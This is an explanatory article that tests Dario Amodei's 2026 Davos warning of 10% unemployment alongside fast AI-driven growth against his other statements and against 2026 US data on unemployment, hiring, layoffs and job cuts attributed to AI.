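# US Jobs Data in 2026 and Dario Amodei's Davos Warning of 10% Unemployment

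## What Amodei said at Davos and what would test it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he said that AI could bring 5 to 10% growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all the goods and services an economy produces) and 10% unemployment at the same time. Unemployment normally falls when output grows quickly, because employers need more workers.

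US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far below the 10% Amodei warned of. Whether that counts against him depends on what he predicted and by when. This is hard to establish because he made at least six public statements on the subject between May 2025 and June 2026, with different numbers and deadlines, and some reports have conflated them.

### The Wall Street Journal interview

PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* dates the interview to Tuesday 20 January 2026, and Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) reports that the Journal's editor-in-chief, Emma Tucker, conducted it. According to the machine transcript Chiang published in *Read With Me*, Amodei called high growth with potentially high unemployment and inequality "the signature of this technology". He said that people assume high growth means plenty of work for everyone because in the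 past it always has, but that "five or 10% GDP growth" alongside 10% unemployment was "not logically inconsistent at all", even though it had never happened before.

Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because something can be logically consistent and never happen. Amodei gave no date, probability or country for the combination, so no single month's unemployment figure could prove him wrong. His surrounding remarks were bolder. He said AI is "going to take us" to very high growth but used "potentially" for the unemployment, which suggests he was surer about the growth.

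His evidence came from software. Some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him that they no longer write code and instead edit what the company's Claude Opus model writes. Anthropic had just built a product, Claude Cowork, in a week and a half, almost entirely with that model. Amodei said that engineers who do only the last 10% of the work still have a job, but "that's not going to last forever", and that whole careers built over decades might disappear. He expected more jobs in the physical world and fewer in knowledge work, with robotics advancing more slowly.

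He also described what he called the nightmare, in which some 10 million people, 7 million of them in and around Silicon Valley, form their own economy, growing at perhaps 50% while everywhere else falls behind. This scenario is about who gets the growth, and it could happen at almost any national unemployment rate. From here on, "the Davos warning" means only his statement that 5 to 10% growth and 10% unemployment could occur together.

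### The panel with Demis Hassabis

Amodei had come to the interview from a panel with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The panel was called "The Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across the whole range of mental work. The World Economic Forum published a transcript. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, chaired the panel and reminded Amodei of his earlier forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. She then said that nobody had yet seen a discernible effect on the labor market, and that the studies she knew of attributed the recent rise in US unemployment to companies hiring too many people after the pandemic.

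Amodei kept to the forecast: "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that." He had made it in late May 2025, nearly eight months earlier, so the period runs from about mid-2026 to mid-2030. He agreed that AI was having no effect on the labor market when he made the forecast, but thought there were now "maybe" "little beginnings" of one in software and coding. He could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior people, and later fewer at the intermediate level. He thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, perhaps a little more, but expected the effect on jobs to take longer because employers and workers need time to adjust.

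Hassabis's forecast was milder. For roughly the next five years, he expected the usual pattern for a breakthrough technology, in which some jobs disappear and new, perhaps more valuable ones appear. He thought AI would begin to affect junior jobs and internships in 2026, and said he could already feel something like a slowdown in hiring. But he thought the new tools could more than make up for it, and he would tell undergraduates to become extremely good at using them, which might serve them better than a traditional internship. By contrast, he called what follows AGI "uncharted territory", and he gave even odds of reaching AGI by the end of the decade.

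Amodei suggested that he and Hassabis might be saying the same thing on different timelines, which seems about half right. They do disagree about the next five years, because Hassabis expects new work to keep up with the losses and Amodei fears that it won't. But both expected weaker demand for junior staff to show up early, so weak junior hiring in 2026 wouldn't show which of them is right. A better test is whether the young people who miss out on those jobs find other work of similar value.

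### The May 2025 forecast and how it got mixed up with Davos

The forecast that Minton Beddoes quoted comes from an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, dated 28 May 2025. Amodei said then that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget balances and 20% of people have no job. He had therefore already combined fast growth with mass unemployment before Davos, where he gave a single unemployment figure instead of a range and set no deadline.

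Axios also reported that Amodei and others feared employers would first stop creating new positions, then stop filling vacant ones, and only then replace existing workers with AI. If so, the damage would appear in hiring well before it appeared in layoffs. It might not show up in unemployment at first either, because the people who would have been hired may be at college, in another job or not looking for work.

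Within two days of the interview, Amodei's Davos figure had been confused with an earlier one. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026) attributes the 10–20% range to his Davos remarks, but that is the Axios figure from the previous May. The Journal's written report, in the passage that Slashdot reproduced, gives 5 to 10% growth and 10% unemployment. Chiang's transcript has the same figures, although the speech recognition printed the "10" twice. Substituting the Axios range doubles the worst case and makes a remark about what is possible look like a renewed forecast.

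### What he wrote and said afterwards

Six days after the interview, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. Its section on jobs explains his reasoning most fully. He repeats the forecast about entry-level jobs and complains that some readers missed the time range and thought he meant AI was already displacing jobs, which he agrees it likely wasn't. He also recalls his earlier suggestion that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible, twice the range he gave at Davos.

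The essay starts with farming, where machines first made farmers more productive, then took over parts of the work, which made the remaining human parts more valuable. Eventually machines did nearly all of it, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat, partly because of the speed of the change and partly because AI companies find what a model can't do and train the next one to do it, which removes the leftover tasks that usually keep people employed. He also thinks that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of intellectual ability, so it affects people of lower ability across many trades, and ability is harder to change than a trade.

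Amodei's argument rests mostly on the range of work AI can do. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for much the same general abilities, so graduates could turn to the other two fields if a machine took over one. If AI takes over all three at once, they have no similar work to turn to, and AI will also be good at whatever new jobs the economy creates. This is why he calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Unemployment after a technological shock is usually temporary because people move to other jobs, but he argues that this time AI is taking over those jobs too.

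One of the objections Amodei answers is based on comparative advantage, the principle that people can still earn a living when a rival is better at everything, by specializing in whatever they are least bad at. He replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even small costs of doing business with humans could make the exchange not worthwhile, and that wages may be very low in any case. Very low wages would not by themselves raise the unemployment rate, because people count as employed however little they earn.

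The verb also changes. In the 2025 Axios article, AI could "wipe out" half of the jobs. In the main text of the essay it could "displace" them, and in a footnote it "will disrupt" them. A disrupted job may still exist, with the same person doing different tasks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting on the essay on 26 January, quoted the "disrupt" version under the label of massive job loss, which is a stronger reading than the word supports.

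In May 2026 Amodei appeared to change course. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an Anthropic event in New York on 5 May, where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if 90% of a job is automated, everyone does the remaining 10%, which expands to fill the whole working day and multiplies each person's output about tenfold. The idea goes back to the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. In the same way, if AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal work gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the number of lawyers may hold steady or even grow.

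Amodei's remarks look more like a shift of emphasis than a change of mind. The January essay contains the same arithmetic, including the 90% and the factor of ten, and uses it to describe the middle stage of the farming story, before the machines do almost everything. At the New York event, Amodei went on to say that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain may behave strangely. Lichtenberg, however, presented the remarks as a new story and suggested that either Amodei had updated on evidence or talk of a bloodbath had become a liability for a company in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

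The emphasis shifted back within weeks. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Fortune (2026) covered on 11 June, Amodei writes of a "decent possibility" that AI causes "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone does to prevent it. He adds that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and says in a footnote that the speed of change may overwhelm Jevons-type adjustments. "Decent possibility" is the closest he comes to giving odds in these statements, and it refers to lasting job loss, without an unemployment figure.

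Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026), a policy paper published alongside the essay, lays out responses for three situations: unemployment of about 5% with a lot of churn underneath, unemployment of about 10%, which it calls "recession-level disruption", and unemployment above its historical peaks while the economy produces record output. The unemployment figure in the Davos warning matches the second situation, but the warning's pairing of booming output with mass joblessness matches the third. Anthropic says nobody can know today which situation will come about, or whether a shock would be temporary or permanent.

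Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has been calmer and more specific than Amodei. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. His forecast is easier to check than anything Amodei said at Davos because it includes a date, a direction and a cause. In September Anthropic described how the US job market could change under three levels of disruption. Jassem (2026) covered it in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, with a headline about losing a fifth of those jobs in four years. A fifth of all white-collar jobs is a different quantity from half of the entry-level ones, and converting either into an unemployment rate requires further assumptions.

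### How the United States counts work

Most of the US figures are based on two monthly government surveys. The household survey, officially the Current Population Survey, asks a sample of households who is working and who is looking for work. The labor force is everyone who has a job or is available for work and has recently looked for it. It excludes retired people, students who aren't looking for work and people who have given up looking. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job.

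Because of that last condition, the unemployment rate can fall even when nobody finds work. In a labor force of 1,000 people with 40 unemployed, the rate is 4.0%. If ten of the 40 give up looking, 30 unemployed remain in a labor force of 990, and the rate drops to 3.0%. A graduate who can't get an office job and serves coffee instead counts as employed, while one who stays on at university without looking for a job isn't counted in the labor force.

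The payroll survey covers employers and produces the monthly number of jobs added or lost. It counts jobs on payrolls, while the household survey counts people, so it counts someone on two payrolls twice and leaves out the self-employed. In the same month, one survey can show employment rising while the other shows it falling. Neither figure shows the cause of a change, so a job lost to AI looks the same as one lost to high interest rates.

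To study causes, researchers use AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is being used to do. They usually start with a list of each occupation's tasks, such as the Labor Department's O*NET catalogue. Some scores are based on judgments of which tasks AI can do. Others are based on records of what people use it for, as in the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's ongoing account of how customers use Claude. Researchers can then check whether workers in highly exposed occupations are doing worse than the rest. McCrory made such a comparison and noted, in Lichtenberg's account, that there is no occupation in the catalogue for which Claude handles every task. A high score doesn't show whether a job will shrink or whether the person in it will simply get more done, which is the point on which the Jevons argument and the "general labor substitute" argument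 differ.

### Which parts the 2026 figures can test

The unemployment rate is the easiest part of the warning to check. It is published every month and has a definition that everyone accepts, and Anthropic gives much the same reasons for making it the main trigger in its policy framework. Figures for 2026 can show how far the country is from 10% and whether it is getting closer, but they can't refute the Davos warning, because it has no deadline. The rate can also stay low while work gets worse, so Anthropic wants governments to also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income.

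The forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs is more specific and harder to measure. An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience, but the standard surveys don't sort jobs that way, so researchers use workers' ages, recent graduation or the wording of job advertisements instead. White-collar work, roughly office and professional work, has no single definition either. "Half" could mean half of the jobs that existed in May 2025 or half of those that would have existed by 2030 without AI, and Amodei hasn't said which. Data from 2026 can still be most informative about this forecast, because he and Hassabis both expected junior hiring to fall first. If young people in exposed occupations were keeping pace with everyone else, that would already be evidence against his account.

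A large loss of entry-level jobs need not produce 10% unemployment. In the earlier example, 960 people in a labor force of 1,000 had jobs. For unemployment to reach 10%, another 60 would have to lose their jobs, keep looking and find nothing. If those 60 were half of all entry-level white-collar workers, such workers must have held 120 of the 960 jobs, or one in eight. Each displaced person who takes other work or stops looking lowers the rate. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could therefore come true while unemployment rose by only a point or two.

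The government publishes GDP every quarter, so figures for 2026 can also show whether growth has come anywhere near 5%. The data would support Amodei's warning only if growth and unemployment were both high at the same time and AI were the cause. An ordinary recession can push unemployment to 10%, but output would be falling, whereas Amodei described fast growth. Growth of 6% with low unemployment would match his hopes for the technology but contradict his worry about jobs.

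Data from 2026 can settle very little about the forecast's timing. Counted from the Axios interview, the one-to-five-year period runs from late May 2026 to May 2030, so only about seven months of those four years will have passed by the end of 2026. Low unemployment through December would rule out only the fastest version of the forecast. The end date is also unclear, because Amodei stood by the original dates on the Davos panel but a moment later said that AI would overwhelm people's ability to adapt "somewhere between a year and five years" from then, which would extend the period to January 2031.

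## The unemployment rate during 2026

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025, two months before Amodei spoke at Davos, to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025. The monthly figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and are adjusted for regular seasonal swings such as holiday hiring. For November 2026, the labor force is October's figure minus the 178,000 decline the bureau reported, and employment is that number minus the unemployed.

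| Month | Unemployment rate | Unemployed (millions) | Employed (millions) | Labor force (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4.4% | 7.6 | 163.7 | 171.3 |
| October 2025 | no data | no data | no data | no data |
| November 2025 | 4.5% | 7.8 | 163.8 | 171.5 |
| December 2025 | 4.4% | 7.5 | 164.0 | 171.5 |
| January 2026 | 4.3% | 7.4 | 163.1 | 170.5 |
| February 2026 | 4.4% | 7.6 | 162.9 | 170.5 |
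| March 2026 | 4.3% | 7.2 | 162.8 | 170.1 |
| April 2026 | 4.3% | 7.4 | 162.6 | 170.0 |
| May 2026 | 4.3% | 7.3 | 162.8 | 170.1 |
| June 2026 | 4.2% | 7.1 | 162.3 | 169.4 |
| July 2026 | 4.1% | 6.9 | 162.2 | 169.1 |
| August 2026 | 4.1% | 7.0 | 162.7 | 169.8 |
| September 2026 | 4.2% | 7.1 | 163.2 | 170.3 |
| October 2026 | 4.1% | 7.1 | 163.6 | 170.7 |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 6.9 | 163.6 | 170.5 |

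October 2025 is blank because a federal government shutdown stopped the collection of that month's household data. November's figures may also be less reliable. *Unemployment Rate Jump Driven By Prime Joblessness, But Caveats Abound*, from the financial news service MNI, pointed to oddities in how the bureau gathered them. The research group Employ America put the November rate at 4.56% at the time, which rounds to 4.6%. The bureau later lowered the rate to 4.5% in its yearly update of the seasonal adjustments.

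The half-point fall over the year is therefore measured from a month when the rate was unusually high and somewhat doubtful. The fall since January, when Amodei gave his warning, is 0.3 points. The 2026 rates could still change by about 0.1 points when the bureau next updates its seasonal adjustments.

### The distance to 10%

In a labor force of 170.5 million, the 10% unemployment in Amodei's Davos warning would mean about 17.1 million unemployed people. The actual number in November was 6.9 million, so reaching 10% would take roughly 10.2 million more, equal to about one in every 16 people who now have a job.

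Amodei set no deadline at Davos, but the forecast he gave Axios in 2025 runs to May 2030. For the rate to reach 10% by then, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by an average of about 240,000 a month for three and a half years. Between January and November 2026, that number fell by nearly 50,000 a month. The pace could change quickly, since unemployment tends to rise fast in recessions, but the rate was falling at the end of 2026.

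These calculations assume that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. If half stopped looking, about 18.5 million people would have to lose their jobs before the unemployment rate reached 10%.

### Why the rate fell in a month when jobs disappeared

The bureau published the November figures on 4 December 2026. Payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, though economists surveyed by Dow Jones had forecast a gain of 86,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%.

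The two numbers come from different surveys, but the household survey alone shows how the rate could fall without job growth. The labor force shrank by 178,000 people and the number of unemployed by about as much, while employment barely changed. The rate fell because fewer people were looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, called this a decline for "the wrong reason". These are net changes, though, so they don't show that 178,000 unemployed people stopped looking. Some may have found jobs while a similar number of older workers retired.

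These changes are also very small for surveys of this kind. The October edition of the bureau's monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), explains that a monthly change in the payroll count must be about 122,000 to be statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance in sampling. For employment in the household survey, the threshold is about 650,000. A loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change and not clearly different from the forecast gain of 86,000. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) relayed the official summary that payrolls were "essentially unchanged" and that employment had changed little in every major industry.

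Revisions are another reason not to rely on one month's figure. The bureau first estimated that employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, then raised the estimate to 60,000 a month later and cut it to 3,000 in December, as Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows. It also lowered its October estimate from 165,000 to 144,000.

The explanation that people gave up looking for work fits the first half of 2026 better than the second. From January to July, the labor force shrank by about 1.4 million and employment by 0.9 million, so the unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force. From July to November, the labor force grew by 1.4 million, and nearly all of the increase was in employment. November's drop of 178,000 undid less than half of October's rise. From January to November, the labor force hardly changed, while the number of unemployed fell by about half a million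 and employment rose by about the same amount.

### The million people who seem to have left

Rainey also reported that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the year. The official series shows it falling from 171.5 million in November 2025 to 170.5 million in November 2026. On those figures, employment was roughly flat, and unemployment fell only because people left the labor force. If true, this would matter a great deal for the Davos warning, since damage from AI could take the form of people leaving the job market.

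But the entire decline happened between December 2025 and January 2026, when the labor force fell by 1.03 million because the bureau changed its population estimates.

The household survey covers about 60,000 households. To produce national totals, statisticians weight each person's answers so that the sample matches the Census Bureau's population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new estimates every January without revising the official figures for earlier months, so the totals jump for reasons unrelated to what people did that month. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* lists population adjustments of 1.12 million, minus 450,000 and 3.05 million in three successive Januaries.

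The January 2026 adjustment cut the estimated population aged 16 and over by only 231,000, but changed its makeup much more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the new estimates contained fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, most of whom don't. When the bureau recalculated December 2025 with the new estimates, the labor force was 1.417 million smaller and employment 1.432 million smaller, while the number of unemployed was only 15,000 higher. The unemployment rate, before seasonal adjustment, was 4.1% with either set of estimates.

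So the unemployment rates in the table are comparable across the break, but the numbers of people in and out of work are not. Subtracting the bureau's correction from the November 2025 figures gives a labor force of about 170.1 million, so it grew by about 400,000 over the following year. With the same correction, employment rose by about 1.3 million, though the official series appears to show none of this growth. These are approximations, because the correction applies to December and isn't seasonally adjusted. The labor force growth is also within the survey's margin of error. *Changes in selected labor force indicators*, a late 2025 table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives a threshold of about 1.08 million for a significant 12-month change in the labor force.

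The payroll survey offers a check because it doesn't use the population estimates. Instead, the bureau anchors it once a year to unemployment insurance tax records. After the latest revisions, it shows about 760,000 more jobs in November 2026 than a year before. That is less than 1.3 million, but both surveys point to employment growth, and neither supports the idea that a million people left work.

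### How few new jobs now hold the rate steady

An increase of 760,000 jobs in a year is modest. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) puts average job growth in 2026 at 71,000 a month, which it calls lackluster compared with earlier years. Unemployment fell anyway because the number of people who need jobs is growing slowly.

The bureau's estimate of the population aged 16 and over rose by 128,000 in October 2026. In November, 61.8% of that population was in the labor force, a share known as the participation rate. If that rate holds, 128,000 more people means roughly 79,000 more in the labor force, and about 76,000 of them need jobs to keep unemployment at 4%.

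An aging population further lowers the number of jobs needed each month, because the participation rate falls as large numbers of people retire, even if nobody of working age gives up looking for work. For illustration, a decline of 0.2 percentage points a year would take about 46,000 people a month out of the labor force and cut the number of jobs needed from 76,000 to about 32,000.

The economist Dean Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, made a similar point to Xinhua about the November report. He said payrolls had grown by an average of 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates was enough to keep unemployment from rising with net immigration near zero. Horsley (2025) had reported for NPR a year earlier that retiring baby boomers and the Trump administration's crackdown on legal and illegal immigration were already reducing the number of jobs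 the economy needed to add.

It is uncertain how much immigration has fallen, and the household survey can't determine the size of the drop because its 2026 results rely on population projections that the Census Bureau made in advance. The projections allow for lower migration, but if fewer people came or more left than projected, the labor force is smaller than the published figure and the number of jobs needed is even lower. The next correction will come with the January 2027 figures.

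Slow growth in the labor force makes the unemployment rate a poorer test of the Davos warning than it would have been a few years ago. If AI had reduced employers' demand by 50,000 jobs a month during 2026, and retirement and lower immigration had reduced the number of new workers by the same amount, unemployment would hardly have moved. There would still have been 600,000 fewer jobs at the end of the year than without AI. When the labor force was growing quickly, the same loss of demand would have raised the rate by about a third of a percentage point.

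### Could people who stopped looking be hiding an effect of AI?

Suppose the missing million were real, AI had displaced all of them, and they all still wanted work. Counting them as unemployed would bring total unemployment to 7.9 million in a labor force of 171.5 million, or 4.6%. That is 0.1 percentage points above the November 2025 rate and well below 10%.

Participation since January is a better guide, because all of the 2026 figures use the same population estimates. It was 62.1% in January, according to the August edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 61.8% in November. The difference is roughly 800,000 people, and counting them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to about 4.5%. Some of them will have retired, however. Participation also didn't decline steadily, since it fell to 61.5% in June, according to the Department of Labor (2026), and then partly recovered.

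A much broader measure would also count everyone outside the labor force who says they want a job, however long ago they last looked. There were 6.0 million such people in October 2026, and together with the 7.1 million unemployed they would make up 7.4% of a labor force enlarged to include them. Only 448,000 of the 6.0 million were what the bureau calls discouraged workers, who had looked for work within the past year but stopped because they believed there were no jobs for them. This group should grow if AI is closing off whole occupations, but it had barely changed from 441,000 in August.

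The bureau's own broad measure, U-6, counts the unemployed, people working part time because they can't get full-time hours, and people who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. Its components give a rate of about 7.9% for October 2026. MNI reported 8.7% for November 2025, so the broad measure fell along with the narrow one. It probably fell again in November 2026, since Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reports an 8% drop in involuntary part-time work that month. If the number of people who wanted a job but hadn't looked recently stayed at its October level, U-6 was about 7.5% in November.

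Economists often use the prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, to separate retirement from displacement. Employ America put it at 80.6% in November 2025, when unemployment was at its recent peak. That was 0.6 points above its average for 2019, before the pandemic. The employed share of the whole population aged 16 and over was 59.3% in both October and November 2026, little different from January. Population ageing should gradually lower that share, so its steadiness suggests that employment held up reasonably well among younger and middle-aged adults as a group.

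In the household survey for October 2026, 27.6% of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, up from the 24.3% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published for November 2025. Fewer people were unemployed, but those who were had more trouble finding work. Weak hiring, whether caused by AI or something else, would produce this pattern.

None of these measures is well suited to testing Amodei's more specific forecast about entry-level jobs. About 780,000 of the unemployed in October were looking for work for the first time, less than half a percent of the labor force. If that number had doubled because employers had stopped hiring beginners, the national rate would have risen from 4.1% to about 4.6%. That rate would miss many of the people affected, and U-6 also leaves out graduates who have settled for full-time work in a café.

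So the unemployment rate might be a few tenths of a point higher if people hadn't left the labor force, but it would still be far below 10%.

### How economists read the November report

Economists disagreed about whether November was a good month. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" in a note quoted by Rainey. He dismissed the fall in payrolls, arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job already has one, so employers have few people left to hire. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan found the report mixed but the job market healthy. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank said that other data showed the market tightening (quoted in Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

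Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the same report "shockingly weak". She described a "low hire, low fire" economy in which few people lose their jobs but few can find new ones. In *A weakening labor market*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, Gould was similarly gloomy and stressed the downward revisions to September and October. Olu Sonola of Fitch Ratings called the report a "shocker" and saw the unemployment rate as its redeeming feature.

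Slow wage growth is the main difficulty for Weinberg's reading. If employers were competing for a shrinking supply of workers, they should be offering more money. Instead, average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021 according to Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor. Inflation was 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought less than a year earlier. The number of unemployed people is a difficulty for the gloomier economists. If the only change were falling demand for workers, that number should be rising, but it was 900,000 lower than in November 2025.

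Long's "low hire, low fire" description avoids both difficulties better than the alternatives. Workers are keeping their jobs, which holds unemployment down, but with few openings elsewhere they have little leverage to ask for a raise. AI could be part of the reason openings are scarce. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas came closest to that idea when he said that job growth would stay slow while rising productivity made up for more of the shortfall, though productivity can rise for many reasons. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) offered a more familiar explanation, that employers were holding back because of high interest rates and inflation.

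## Hiring, layoffs and job cuts attributed to AI

Unemployment can stay low in a "low hire, low fire" job market because the number of unemployed people depends on layoffs and other flows as well as hiring. The number rises when people lose or leave a job and look for another, or when they start looking after time outside the labor force, as new graduates do. It falls when unemployed people find work or stop looking.

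Suppose a labor force of 1,000 includes 40 unemployed people. Each month 10 workers lose their jobs, 10 unemployed people find work, 4 people start looking for work and 4 stop looking. Unemployment stays at 40, or 4.0%.

If employers take on only 7 unemployed people a month and nothing else changes, unemployment rises to 43 after one month and 46 after two. But it stays at 40 if job losses also fall to 7 a month, or if they continue at 10 but only 2 people start looking for work and 5 give up. In both of those cases the rate is still 4.0%, yet an unemployed person's chance of finding work in a given month has dropped from 25% to 17.5%. For someone who keeps looking, the average search grows from four months to nearly six.

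### Openings, hires, quits and layoffs

The government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) measures hiring and job losses each month at a sample of about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) defines a job opening as a position that could start within 30 days and for which the employer is recruiting outside the workplace. Hires include people who move from another employer and people who were out of work. Layoffs and discharges include firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs, so there are well over a million a month even in good times.

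The figures below, in millions, come from that release, three editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) and *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The October 2026 quits and layoffs are approximations from the rates in Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

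| Month | Openings | Hires | Quits | Layoffs and discharges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| December 2025 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| July 2026 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| September 2026 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | Newsroom America |
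| October 2026 | 7.7 | 5.4 | about 3.3 | about 1.6 | Newsroom America, Irwin |

These are first estimates, which the bureau later revises. The October 2025 row is the least reliable because the bureau suspended one of its usual corrections that month around the government shutdown. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that hiring or layoffs got worse during 2026.

Hiring was slower than in 2019. In October 2026 employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of their workforce, while 2.1% of workers quit and 1.0% were laid off or fired. In 2019 the same survey's monthly averages were about 3.9%, 2.3% and 1.2%. On payrolls of roughly 159 million, the gap in hiring is about 800,000 people a month. Workers in 2026 were therefore less likely to lose a job than in 2019, but employers were filling fewer openings for those who needed one.

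Most of this decline came well before 2026. The hires rate was already 3.4% in October 2024, so AI products released since then can't explain the drop to that level. Hiring has also fallen partly because fewer people are quitting. Employers often replace people who leave, and each replacement may leave a vacancy elsewhere. Carbonaro reported an estimate from the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor that about 349,000 fewer people a month are quitting than would be expected given workers' dissatisfaction with their career opportunities. Fewer quits reduce hiring without any loss of jobs, but they still make it harder to get a first job.

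Job openings recovered more than hiring did. Between the first estimates for December 2025 and October 2026, openings rose by 1.2 million and monthly hires by 0.1 million. Irwin noted that white-collar fields seen as vulnerable to AI accounted for much of October's increase in openings. Openings rose that month by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The overall increase was 214,000, so openings in all other industries fell by a combined 56,000.

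This fits poorly with the idea that employers have stopped wanting office workers, but it is only one month of data. A year earlier, the bureau's first estimate of all openings in finance and insurance was 224,000, so a one-month gain of 162,000 looks suspiciously large. The bureau described total openings as little changed. Openings also don't always lead to hires, and the figures don't show whether these jobs were entry-level.

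The layoff rate is better evidence, because a wave of AI layoffs big enough to raise national unemployment should have pushed it up, and Irwin described it as near historic lows. But employers can also shrink without laying anyone off. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a summary of what businesses tell its regional banks, reported that employers were limiting staff numbers through hiring freezes, replacement-only hiring and attrition in more districts than through layoffs. A few firms said AI had replaced entry-level positions, according to Fortune (2025).

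Amodei feared roughly this order, in which employers stop creating and filling positions before they replace anyone. Cautious employers do the same when borrowing is expensive.

### How Challenger counts cuts attributed to AI

JOLTS doesn't record why employers let people go. The most widely quoted figures on the reasons come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts US employers announce. CME Group (2026) says the tally is based on state labor departments' data on mass layoffs and advises caution, because the tally doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

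Challenger, Gray & Christmas began recording AI as a separate reason for job cuts in 2023. Its *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) describes two cases that show how much this classification depends on the employer's wording. Visa said it would shrink its workforce by 7% to become more efficient as AI changed how people work, so Challenger attributed those cuts to AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. Because the hospital hadn't made clear what the software was, Challenger recorded the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

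That vaguer category held 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only those 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the growth in the AI count may therefore come from employers naming AI where they used to give the vaguer reason. The cuts listed by reason in the July report add up exactly to the total, so Challenger assigns each cut to a single reason. When a company cuts jobs because of both weak demand and AI, each cut is counted under only one of them.

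The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI varied widely in 2026. Prokerala's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026) shows that AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7% in January to about 40% in May, when the count reached a record 38,579. It was down to 1,265 by October and rose to 20,992 in November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. AI's ability to replace workers is unlikely to have fallen and recovered that quickly. The count depends heavily on when a few large companies announce their plans.

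Challenger records the full number of cuts a company announces, even when the cuts will take years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led all states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan probably explains much of the month's increase.

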